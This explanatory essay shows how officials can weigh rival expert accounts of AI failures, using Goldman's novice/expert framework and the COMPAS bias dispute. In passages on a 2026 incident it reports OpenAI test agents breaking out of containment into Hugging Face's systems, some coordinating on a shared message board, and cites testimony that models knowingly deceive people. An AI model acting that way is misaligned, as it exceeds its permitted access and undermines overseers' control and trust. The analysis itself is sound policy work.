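# How policymakers can adjudicate between conflicting technical claims about AI failures

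## Why officials must judge technical claims they cannot check

When an artificial intelligence system causes harm, a legislator, regulator or judge usually has to decide what to do about it. The people who can explain the failure include the company that built the system, academic researchers, security engineers and campaigners who already distrusted the company. They often name different causes, and they all know more about the technology than the official does. The official has to act on one of their accounts, or a mixture of them, without being able to redo the technical work.

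Judging technical claims without being able to check them is an old problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a layperson can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Officials who deal with AI cannot avoid the problem, because the law already depends on technical claims. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, point out that the European Union's AI Act uses scores on standard tests to sort models by risk.

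In July 2026, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform other developers use. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, attributed the behavior to training and to competitive pressure on companies, according to NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*. Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois faulted OpenAI for assessing the model's intent only once, at the start of the test, as Ramesh (2026) reported in *When the sandbox won't hold*. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) blamed managers who let the tests continue after warnings.

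### What the choice of cause decides

These explanations lead to different laws. If containment was too weak to keep the agents off other people's computers, the obvious remedy is a security standard. If training produced the behavior, a security standard leaves the cause in place, and lawmakers will look to testing before release or to limits on the models themselves. If managers ignored warnings, the remedy is liability, which makes the company pay for the damage and deters other companies from doing the same.

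Senators heard much of this range at one hearing on September 30, 2026, which Liu (2026) described in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, said that models already knowingly deceive people, and asked for independent evaluations and stronger monitoring. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged senators to consider strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, which would make companies pay whether or not they were careless. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos was more worried about attackers who use AI to work faster, and wanted better sharing of threat information.

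If officials misdiagnose an AI failure, their remedy can leave the harm unaddressed. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 cases from a public database of AI incidents and sorted the routes to harm into six types, including misuse, system errors and failures of human oversight. Hoffmann argues that security measures help against misuse and attacks but do nothing when a system causes harm simply because of the setting in which it is deployed. Testing reduces errors but does not make human supervisors more attentive.

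The cause officials accept also affects who is held responsible for a past failure. Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who examine the model's behavior before the managers' decisions risk building the company's defense for it.

Still, knowing the cause of a failure is not enough to choose the best remedy. Road safety researchers learned this from studies such as a 2008 American survey, which attributed the "critical reason" for 94 percent of crashes to drivers. Hauer (2019), in *Crash Causation Studies*, questions the usefulness of such figures and quotes an earlier study's warning that even where the cause is human, changing drivers' behavior may not be the most cost-effective solution. A crash barrier, for example, protects careless drivers without making them more careful. Similarly, an official could accept that training made an AI agent reckless and still conclude that better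 containment is the cheapest protection.

### Novices, experts and two kinds of evidence

A novice is someone who cannot judge a technical claim on its merits, however skilled they are in other fields. A senator who used to be a trial lawyer is a novice about how companies train AI models, and so is a network engineer who has never trained one. Goldman assumes that novices will remain novices because they lack the time, money or ability to learn the field before they have to decide. The assumption applies to an official who has a hearing next month.

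Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a field than most people, and the skill to apply them to new questions. A person can be famous as an expert and still be wrong about most things in the field. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, for someone who knows what evidence exists and what the leading researchers make of it, whether or not that person's own answers are right. A good legislative aide might reach that level in a few months. The aide could then help a senator see where the experts disagree, but that would not show which side is correct.

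Novices can draw on two kinds of evidence. Direct evidence, such as logs, code or a repeated test, is about the technical question itself. Indirect evidence is about the people who make the claims, such as their credentials, their interests or their track record (how often their earlier checkable claims turned out true). Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each eyewitness was there and how good that witness's eyesight is.

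Whether evidence is direct depends partly on who is looking at it. A server log is direct evidence for a security engineer, but a senator who receives the same log as an exhibit has to rely on someone else to interpret it, and must then judge whether to trust that person.

### How two causal claims can both be true

To decide whether an act caused a harm, lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened but for the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this "but for" test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal law and the law of civil wrongs. A plain version appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a model jury instruction for job discrimination cases: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

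Hermann and Hermann, who write about foreign policy decisions, describe a car crash that makes a good exercise. On a rainy night, a speeding car skids off a curve and overturns. The driver, who wore no seatbelt, dies of head injuries. An autopsy finds alcohol just below the legal limit. Days later, the towing company tells the police that the brakes were defective, and later still the highways department reports earlier trouble at the same spot.

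A speeding car with faulty brakes that runs off a curve might have held the road at a lower speed, and it might also have held it with sound brakes. If so, the police officer who blames the speed and the towing company that blames the brakes are both right. They contradict each other only if one of them adds that the other's factor made no difference. When experts give different causes for an AI failure, an official can ask each of them whether they deny that the other cause mattered or think their own mattered more.

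The speed, the brakes and the rain are contributing causes, meaning conditions without which a failure would have been less likely or less severe. This standard is easier to meet than the "but for" test, and it suits events that nobody can repeat. It also covers the missing seatbelt, which did not send the car off the road but may have made the crash fatal. Experts similarly told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that any or all of the gaps in safety, security, monitoring and alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers intend) could have contributed.

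When several wrongful acts were each necessary for a harm, courts commonly hold every wrongdoer liable for all of it. A company therefore gains little by proving that someone else's mistake was also necessary.

The "but for" test can break down when two omissions overlap. Suppose the garage never repaired the brakes and the driver never touched the pedal. Repairing the brakes would have changed nothing because the driver did not use them, and pressing the pedal would have changed nothing because the brakes did not work. Neither omission passes the test, and courts mostly impose no liability in such cases. This matters for AI because complaints against developers are often about things left undone. A developer whose staff ignored an alarm might argue that the shutdown procedure would have failed anyway.

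People keep asking for *the* cause because they want it for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three: predicting and producing outcomes, explaining a past event, and assigning responsibility. A highway engineer, a coroner and a prosecutor can each name a different cause for the same crash without any of them being mistaken. Much of the disagreement after an AI failure arises because engineers want to know what to repair and prosecutors want to know whom to charge.

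### Four kinds of dispute, and which of them experts can settle

Some disputes are about what happened, such as whether an AI agent reached the open internet or when staff saw the first alert. Experts can settle these if they have the records, and a novice can follow much of the answer.

Disputes over why an AI failure happened are harder to settle. Experts can rule out some causes by testing whether a model behaves differently with different training or safeguards. But after a single event, they may find several contributing causes and have no agreed way to rank them. The ranking depends partly on whether the purpose is to fix the system or to assign blame, and engineering skill cannot determine which purpose to choose.

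Other disputes are over words. Mogull's *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026) stresses that the model broke out to achieve its objective. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to "misaligned strategies." Mogull and OpenAI could agree on everything in the logs and still disagree about whether to call the break-in misalignment. If "misalignment" means a model pursuing ends or using means that its developers did not intend, the break-in counts, because OpenAI did not intend the means. If the word covers only ends, the break-in may not count. Nguyen and colleagues object to the word itself, arguing that a model's outputs result from decisions that people made.

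Experts can explain how each side uses a term and check whether the facts fit each use, but they cannot show which definition a statute ought to adopt. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking whether a claim concerns something measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstraction such as "intelligence," and then asking what anyone tested.

Word choice also matters legally. Under the common law, a defendant can escape liability when a responsible person later steps in and deliberately causes the harm. That doctrine concerns human beings, but calling an agent "rogue" encourages people to picture software in the same role. This may be the best reason to take the complaint of Nguyen and colleagues seriously.

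The last kind of dispute, over what should be done, involves both forecasts and values. At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, argued that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that Beijing would let AI agents operate freely in an economy it controls so closely. They disagreed about Chinese policy, a subject on which an AI engineer is as much a novice as a senator is on training AI models. Deciding how much delay a given gain in safety is worth requires a value judgment, which elected officials have better standing to make than any witness.

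*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tried to measure what people in such debates disagree about, using language models to break down the arguments of guests on a technology podcast into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On whether AI threatens human survival, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about current facts. Definitions and values played a larger part in disagreements about AI and human relationships. A single debate can contain both kinds of disagreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether displaced workers will recover without government help, which evidence could settle. They also disagree about whether the change is worth the instability, which evidence could not settle.

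After an AI failure, people often dispute the facts themselves because of how companies build and test AI.

### Why AI failures are harder to check than car crashes

After an AI failure, the developer holds most of the evidence, whereas police at a car crash can photograph the tread marks themselves. Nguyen and colleagues observe that nearly everything the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from four sources: a report by OpenAI, a conference talk by OpenAI's researchers, a blog post by Hugging Face, and a report by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The outside report did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how good OpenAI's own investigation was, both of which a court deciding on liability would want to know. Congress had to ask OpenAI for information, and The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging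 Face* (2026) describes its demand for documents and answers to 16 questions.

Missing evidence can also bias a conclusion. Hoffmann explains that outsiders rarely see how developers made their decisions, and therefore treats harm as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. That rule is reasonable for a researcher, but a regulator who adopted it would give companies a reason to disclose less.

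A second difficulty is that a failure may not recur when someone repeats the test. Language models' outputs are partly random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI launched, or 7 percent, took part in the break-in. Suppose an outside laboratory reran the test with ten agents, each with an independent 7 percent chance of joining in. It would see no break-in 48 percent of the time. With fifty agents, that figure falls to about 3 percent.

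The real situation is worse because the agents did not act independently. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on a shared board, and a small group without one might never do anything similar. So a rerun in which the failure did not occur would be weak evidence that the original account was wrong. The "but for" test then means comparing how often the failure occurs with and without a safeguard, which can take thousands of runs. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, so outsiders cannot do those runs without the company's help.

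Most of the experts themselves have a stake in the industry or in its critics. Of the five witnesses Liu quotes from the hearing, Painter and Hobbhahn lead organizations that evaluate models, and Hobbhahn asked for more evaluation. Gaudette's firm sells industrial security. Daniel Kokotajlo, who warned of AI systems that build other AI systems, used to work at OpenAI and now runs a group concerned with AI's future. Ohm has no such tie but specializes in law. Among the critics, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI the day before the hearing, and its case depends on a court finding that the company broke California's computer-access law.

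It is hard to find experts on AI failures who have no stake in the answer, since people mostly learn how advanced models fail by building, testing or attacking them for a living. Their claims may still be true. Someone who sincerely believes that testing prevents disasters may well start a testing organization. Officials who refused to hear anyone with an interest would have few people left to ask, so they have to treat interests as one piece of indirect evidence among others.

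## Philosophical accounts of how a novice can choose between experts

A novice who hears two experts contradict each other faces what Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople can only trust experts blindly, because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can have other reasons for trusting an expert. A senator who can't follow an engineer's argument may still have good grounds for thinking it is stronger than a rival's.

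Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments the rivals make against each other, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the rivals (including degrees and licenses), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can check it, and exoteric if a novice can. For a senator, the claim that training made a model reckless is esoteric, while the claim that the company received a warning email is exoteric if someone produces the email. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric. The novice usually cannot check the evidence, and cannot tell how strongly it supports the conclusion because the other expert will deny that it supports it.

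A statement can become exoteric, or checkable by novices, with time. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. If the same person repeatedly gets such predictions right, novices can conclude, without knowing any astronomy, that this person knows something they do not.

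A novice can also judge experts by their repairs, since a driver who cannot diagnose an engine can still tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished. Goldman points out that success is stronger evidence of expertise when there were many possible answers. A doctor who picks the right drug from tens of thousands is unlikely to have done so by luck.

Novices can check some claims about AI failures later, as they can check a predicted eclipse. If an engineer says that agents would stop breaking out once they lost their shared message board, a senator cannot judge the claim today but can count the breakouts after a laboratory has run the agents without the board.

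### Arguments, credentials and interests

Before any such result comes in, the novice must judge the experts mainly by how they perform in debate. Goldman suggests watching whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. He calls the first expert's advantage dialectical superiority and treats it as a fallible sign that this expert knows more. Quick and smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because a good debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing the subject.

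A German television debate shows how badly this cue can fail. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* by Thomas Grundmann describes a talk show in January 2019, when German cities were considering bans on diesel cars because of nitrogen oxides. The chest specialist Dieter Köhler denied that small breaches of the legal limit were harmful. He appealed to common sense, arguing that smokers inhale far higher concentrations and do not die within months. His opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited figures from many studies.

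Köhler and his opponent were both professors, and their debate left the audience baffled. But Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides. His opponent was still studying their effects, and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field agreed with him. Grundmann notes that viewers could have learned all this from Wikipedia.

Credentials can distinguish trained people from untrained ones, but they seldom settle a choice between two trained experts. Goldman regards a degree as a form of agreement by other experts, because universities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the field considers fundamental. In the German case, the deciding issue was whether Köhler's training covered the question.

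On experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap gives a novice reason to trust a favorable result less when a drug company paid for the study. The gap alone does not show that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies may have chosen to test their most promising drugs.

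Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field than about one expert's bias, because a novice who consults more people from the field will encounter the same bias. For example, researchers who compete for funding may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders.

### When agreement adds evidence

The most natural way to settle a disagreement is to count heads. Goldman shows with probability theory that the count can mislead.

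Suppose an official wants to know whether a stronger barrier would have kept a group of AI agents contained. At the start, yes and no seem equally likely. Every available expert is right about such questions 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. One of them says yes. To revise the odds, the official uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of hearing "yes" if the answer is yes ÷ chance of hearing "yes" if the answer is no)

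The official starts with odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by 0.7 divided by 0.3, which gives odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 70 percent. If a second expert investigates independently and also says yes, the official multiplies by the same fraction again, and the odds become 49 to 9, or 84 percent. A third independent expert who says yes brings them to 343 to 27, or 93 percent.

Now suppose that the second and third experts simply repeat the first. They would have said yes whether or not the first expert was right, so their yes is equally likely in both cases. The fraction is 1, and the probability stays at 70 percent.

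| Who has spoken | Odds of yes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| One expert says yes | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Two independent experts say yes | 49 to 9 | 84% |
| Three independent experts say yes | 343 to 27 | 93% |
| Three say yes, but two of them repeat the first | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Three say yes and two say no, all independently | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Three say yes, but two of them repeat the first; two say no independently | 3 to 7 | 30% |

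In the last row, the minority is probably right. One expert can also outweigh several less reliable ones. For example, an expert who is right 90 percent of the time and disagrees with two independent experts who are each right 70 percent of the time still has a 62 percent chance of being right.

Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who agrees with a colleague 40 percent of the time, whether or not the colleague is right, adds no evidence by agreeing, despite often disagreeing. Many real experts fall between copying and independence. If the second expert agrees 90 percent of the time when the first is right and 60 percent when the first is wrong, agreement raises the probability that the first is right from 70 to 78 percent.

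An expert can earn that extra weight by running a separate experiment or by looking hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons. If a hundred commentators repeat OpenAI's chronology of the Hugging Face break-in, it is no better supported than when OpenAI published it. If some of them have tested OpenAI's explanation against the available evidence, their agreement with it adds support.

Experts who work separately can still share an error if they use the same method. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines one person who tells the sex of a chicken by its head movements and millions who tell it by its strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. If the one person says female and the millions say male, an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions provide the result of only one method. Barnett's rule is that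 agreement counts as a single opinion if one could have predicted it with certainty in advance. By that rule, ten laboratories that run the same flawed test on a model give an official little more evidence than one laboratory would.

Goldman concludes that a novice may side with the majority when nearly all the experts agree and the novice has reason to think they criticize one another's views. When the experts are more evenly divided, the novice would need to know how reliable and how independent each side is, and often has no way to find out.

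### Coady's objection

The philosopher David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, thinks Goldman is too hard on followers and denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster 2013), a guide written for Australia's Parliamentary Library, sets out his reasoning. Some people are poor meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. If such a person adopts one forecaster's view without looking at the sky, that choice is evidence that the forecaster is good.

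The example in the table does not show this effect, because it assumes that the official already knows how reliable each expert is. Suppose the first expert is equally likely to be excellent, and right 90 percent of the time, or a bluffer who is right half the time. The official should still give the expert's answer a 70 percent chance of being right. Then the expert is endorsed by a colleague who knows nothing about the question but can tell excellent experts from bluffers 80 percent of the time. The expert is now 80 percent likely to be excellent, and the probability that the answer is right rises to 82 percent. If a second independent expert had agreed with the first instead, the probability would have been only slightly higher, at 84 percent.

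Coady is right about such cases, but they weaken Goldman's result less than they seem to. A good judge of experts is more likely to follow people who are right than people who are wrong, so that judge's agreement has some weight under Goldman's own condition. Barnett, who defends the importance of independence, also grants that copying a source after checking its reliability can add a little support. Coady does refute the cruder rule that only people who have studied the question themselves should count.

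Coady also objects to treating teamwork as a defect. Climate scientists rely on one another because nobody could take measurements all over the world for decades alone, and he says scientists who thought they could would deserve less trust. Similarly, one investigator of an AI failure may understand the network and another the model, so together they can reach a better finding than either could alone. An official who hears that finding from both of them should still count it only once.

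### Anderson's tests for citizens

Goldman considers novices in general, while Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, considers voters. If citizens cannot judge the science behind a policy, their consent to it may seem meaningless. Anderson answers that they need only judge which scientists deserve trust and whether those scientists agree.

Elizabeth Anderson proposes three tests that citizens can use to judge experts. The first is expertise, ranked by training and achievement. A doctorate counts for more than a first degree, and active research for more than a doctorate. The second is honesty. Warning signs include fraud, selective use of evidence and misrepresentation of opponents' views. The third is epistemic responsibility, meaning willingness to answer to other experts. People fail this test if they avoid peer review or keep repeating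 a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Once citizens have identified the trustworthy experts, they can look for a consensus among them.

Anderson applied the tests to the claim that human activity is warming the climate. She concluded that anyone with internet access and basic research skills could find out whom to believe, partly because people who deny the claim tend to avoid peer review. Grundmann adds that signs of dishonesty or bias count against an expert, but their absence proves little, since people who know nothing can be honest too.

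Some of these tests work poorly for a recent AI failure. Climate scientists had decades to reach a consensus, but officials may have to act on an AI failure within weeks. Avoiding peer review is also a weaker warning sign when the main evidence comes from a company's own incident report, which no journal has reviewed. Checking whether an expert answers refutations works better. An aide can find the strongest published objection to a witness's account and see whether the witness has replied to it.

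Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) object in *Non experts* that writers who follow Goldman imagine novices as competent and unbiased. Experiments have since tested how real people, including officials, use cues to choose between experts. The philosophical question is whether those cues would work even for a careful novice.

### Levy's objection that the tests need expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that the features Goldman and Anderson list would not help a novice choose between experts. He agrees that reliable experts tend to have these features, but says that only someone with expertise can tell who has them in a disputed case.

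Dissenters from an expert consensus rarely deny that most experts disagree with them, but say that the majority suffers from groupthink. To judge that charge, a novice must know how much scientists in the field should rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy. For example, a biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust. The right amount differs from field to field, and outsiders do not know what it is.

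The other tests have similar problems. An industry can hire polished debaters. It can also find allies with the best credentials, as people who cast doubt on climate science did with Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Dissenters accused of bias reply that mainstream scientists need grants and want prestige.

Even track records may be in dispute. Of the studies Levy cites on the 2008 recession, two linked it to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, while another found evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists cannot agree on whether a recession increases deaths, a novice cannot judge whether anyone's predictions about it were right.

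Levy compares a novice who chooses between experts with an expert who passes judgment outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If a physicist's verdict on epidemiology is suspect, a novice's should be more so. On his account, people who use tests to choose between experts only extend trust they already have. When they check credentials, for example, someone who trusts universities will trust the professor, while someone who trusts a contrarian news channel will trust its guests.

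Levy would rather change the surroundings in which people choose. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, governments and trade associations found other ways to guarantee quality. He wants similar arrangements that help reliable sources reach more people and make real experts easier to notice than charlatans.

This argument is strong for citizens who follow a long public controversy. Levy observes that in such disputes, people would usually have used any useful test already. But a dispute over an AI failure may be only weeks old, and nobody may have done the easy checks yet. With such a check, the German viewers could have found out that Köhler had never studied nitrogen oxides.

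Levy's remedy also raises the original problem again, because whoever arranges for reliable sources to reach more people must first know which sources are reliable. Legislators and regulators would make some of those arrangements, and they are novices too.

### Huang's warning about track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and his main regret is that novices can rarely get them. Huang, in *Track Records*, asks what would happen if everyone could see complete and correctly scored records. She simulated a community of scientists who try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, with six possible answers from never to always.

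In each of 100 rounds, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They then combine their own conclusion with the average view of the colleagues who have best predicted the tosses so far. Some rely mostly on their own tosses and others mostly on colleagues. They also differ in how many colleagues they consult, from the top 5 percent to the top half.

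Huang ran the simulation 600 times and compared it with a version in which the scientists ignored one another's opinions. The scientists who followed those with the best records were less accurate on average. Their prestige, which Huang measured by who consulted whom, was also a much poorer guide to who was right.

Early luck explains much of this. After a few tosses, some scientists have excellent records by chance, and everyone moves toward their views. Once opinions have converged, the records no longer separate good scientists from bad ones, because a coin toss barely distinguishes someone who puts the chance of heads at 70 percent from someone who puts it at 72.

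Luck can mislead an official who scores experts on only a few predictions. Someone who guesses at random has a 19 percent chance of getting at least four out of five yes-or-no questions right, but only about a 0.3 percent chance of getting at least 35 out of 50 right.

Huang tried two corrections. The scientists' accuracy improved greatly when they waited until the 51st round to consult anyone, but only modestly when half of them chose their informants at random, which weakened the stars' influence. Huang doubts that real scientists can often wait, because experiments are expensive and predictions take time to come true.

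The scientists in the simulation change their own minds after looking at track records, which makes them too alike to tell apart. When they ignored one another, long records did pick out the accurate ones, so the simulation does not show that track records are useless to an outsider. Huang also discusses a rival model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult and see only the results of those they consult. In that model, the community ends up relying on its most reliable members.

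An official can therefore reduce the danger by collecting each expert's judgment before the experts hear one another. It also helps to check how many predictions an expert's reputation is based on, because someone who became famous for one early warning about AI may have been lucky, and may since have influenced the other witnesses.

### What officials can do that citizens cannot

The best defense of Goldman against Levy is that officials can investigate as well as listen. Jurors, whom Goldman mentions, cannot leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record, but a legislative committee can demand documents, pay for tests and call witnesses back. It can therefore turn some esoteric claims into exoteric ones, which officials can check themselves, before it decides.

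Two engineers might disagree about the message board that the agents shared in the Hugging Face incident. One says it caused most of the break-ins, and the other says it made little difference. The committee could ask each to write down how often the agents would break out without it. A laboratory could then run many agents without the board, and anyone could compare the result with the two predictions.

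Levy could answer that the losing engineer will call the test unfair, as climate contrarians dispute the temperature record. That objection is likely if the engineers first see the test's design after the result, but harder to make if both approved it beforehand. The committee must still trust the laboratory, but a laboratory that gains nothing from either answer is easier to trust than two engineers with reputations at stake.

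Officials can also check whether experts are independent without judging how much deference is healthy in their field. They can ask each expert what they examined personally, who gave it to them, and which other experts they spoke to before reaching a view. The answers are exoteric, so if five witnesses all relied on one company's summary of its logs, a novice can see that their testimony is not independent evidence of what the logs contain.

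Other criteria on Goldman's list are still useful, but more limited. A financial interest is a reason to ask for more evidence, though it seldom shows which side is wrong when both have one. Near-unanimous agreement among people who have examined the evidence separately deserves great weight, but it will rarely exist for a recent AI failure. Performance in debate deserves the least weight because it is the easiest to fake.

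The reply does not cover every technical claim. No laboratory can test now whether AI systems will be uncontrollable in five years, and outsiders cannot rerun a failure if the developer will not release the model. On such questions Levy is largely right, and officials who rely on credentials and demeanor will mostly side with the experts they already trusted.

### The guide for Australian legislators

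Thomas and Buckmaster adapted Goldman's list for policymakers. Australia's House of Representatives considered fewer than 30 pieces of legislation a year in its first five years, and an average of 220 a year from 2008 to 2012. Many now concern technical subjects that members cannot master. They recast Goldman's sources as five questions: Can I make sense of the arguments? Which expert seems more credible? Who has the numbers? Are there relevant interests or biases? What are the experts' track records?

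They then set the first question aside, because anyone who could judge the arguments directly would no longer be a novice. They want policymakers to decide whom to believe using what they call social expertise, the everyday skill of judging people, and to leave judging what to believe to specialists.

Their discussion of cold fusion shows how the questions can give conflicting answers. Credentials and past success both favored the chemist Martin Fleischmann, who helped found the field, had an outstanding record and was a Fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. But the scientific community had rejected the effect, and a layperson who followed the news could tell. Here the consensus was the better guide, but it was available only because the controversy had run its course, and the authors concede that policymakers often cannot wait for that.

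They also warn against equating expertise with qualifications. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, British government scientists attributed radioactive contamination in the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England, to the fallout. Local sheep farmers suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, partly because they remembered its misleading statements about earlier contamination. The farmers also knew the land and animals better than the scientists did. An official who has dealt with an AI company through several incidents may have the same advantage over an outside scholar who knows more about the technology.

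Thomas and Buckmaster report an objection by the argumentation scholar Frank Zenker to using experts' interests to judge their claims. To show that a bias has distorted an expert's conclusion, a critic must show that the evidence does not support it, which makes mentioning the bias unnecessary. The objection works for other experts, who can check the evidence, but a novice cannot, so the expert's interests remain a useful clue. Zenker also cites findings that experts who disclose a conflict of interest may overstate their conclusions to compensate, so officials who require disclosure should not assume that it has dealt with the problem.

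Thomas and Buckmaster advise using the questions together, which they say makes them more reliable. Goldman's arithmetic shows that this is true only if the answers are at least partly independent. A professor's post at a famous university, the praise of colleagues and the support of most of the field may all reflect the opinion of one group. An official who counts them separately makes the same mistake as one who counts three experts who copied each other. A prediction that came true in public adds independent evidence, because it does not depend on what the professor's colleagues think.

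## Two earlier disputes: a criminal risk score and a reasoning test

Picking the more trustworthy expert does not always settle a dispute. In 2016, journalists and a software company disagreed about whether a criminal risk score was biased, and both had correct figures. In 2025, Apple researchers doubted that AI models can reason. A reply to them turned out to be partly a joke, but it contained a correct objection that a novice could have checked.

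### ProPublica and Northpointe

COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people, based on its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk score.

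The story compared two people arrested for petty theft. COMPAS gave a woman with four juvenile misdemeanors an 8, and she did not reoffend. It gave a man with two armed robberies on his record a 3, and he later committed grand theft.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, reanalyzed the same data and rejected the charge. Its main evidence was that about the same share of Black and white defendants with high-risk scores went on to reoffend. A judge could therefore give a high-risk score equal weight whatever the defendant's race.

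The clues that novices use to choose between experts were little help here, because the two sides had correctly measured different things. Northpointe had a product to protect, which was a reason to doubt it. But its *Response to ProPublica* stressed that predictive modeling is a specialized field, which was a reason to doubt the journalists.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two measures are linked by simple arithmetic:

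FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend. Northpointe relied on this measure.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labeled low risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but are labeled high risk. ProPublica's main complaint was about this measure.

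The formula follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend. A tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 labels 300 of them high risk. Those 300 are 60 percent of everyone it labels high risk, so it labels 500 people high risk in total, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are among the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 percent.

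If the base rate is 0.3 and nothing else changes, the false positive rate falls to about 17 percent:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labeled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| All high-risk labels | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Changing the tool to remove this inequality would create another. If a legislature required a false positive rate of 17 percent in both groups and the tool still caught 60 percent of reoffenders in each, a high-risk label would be right 78 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent in the second. If the designers met that requirement but kept the label equally reliable in both groups, the tool would miss 74 percent of reoffenders in the first group and 40 percent in the second. The conflict would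 disappear only if both groups reoffended at the same rate or the tool never wrongly labeled anyone high risk.

In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found a larger gap partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

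Some critics said ProPublica's cutoff of 4 for "high risk" was too low and suggested 7. Chouldechova found a large gap at 7 as well.

### The choice left to courts and legislators

In the *Washington Post*, Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) traced the disagreement to an ethical question about what makes such a tool fair. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care most about the false positive rate, while a judge interpreting a high-risk label cares more about how often the label is right.

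Which measure matters more may depend on how the score is used. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If those sentences were three years and one year, the false positive rates in the table would add about five and a half months to the average sentence of people in the first group who would not have reoffended. But some programs use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, and a high-risk label may be an advantage there.

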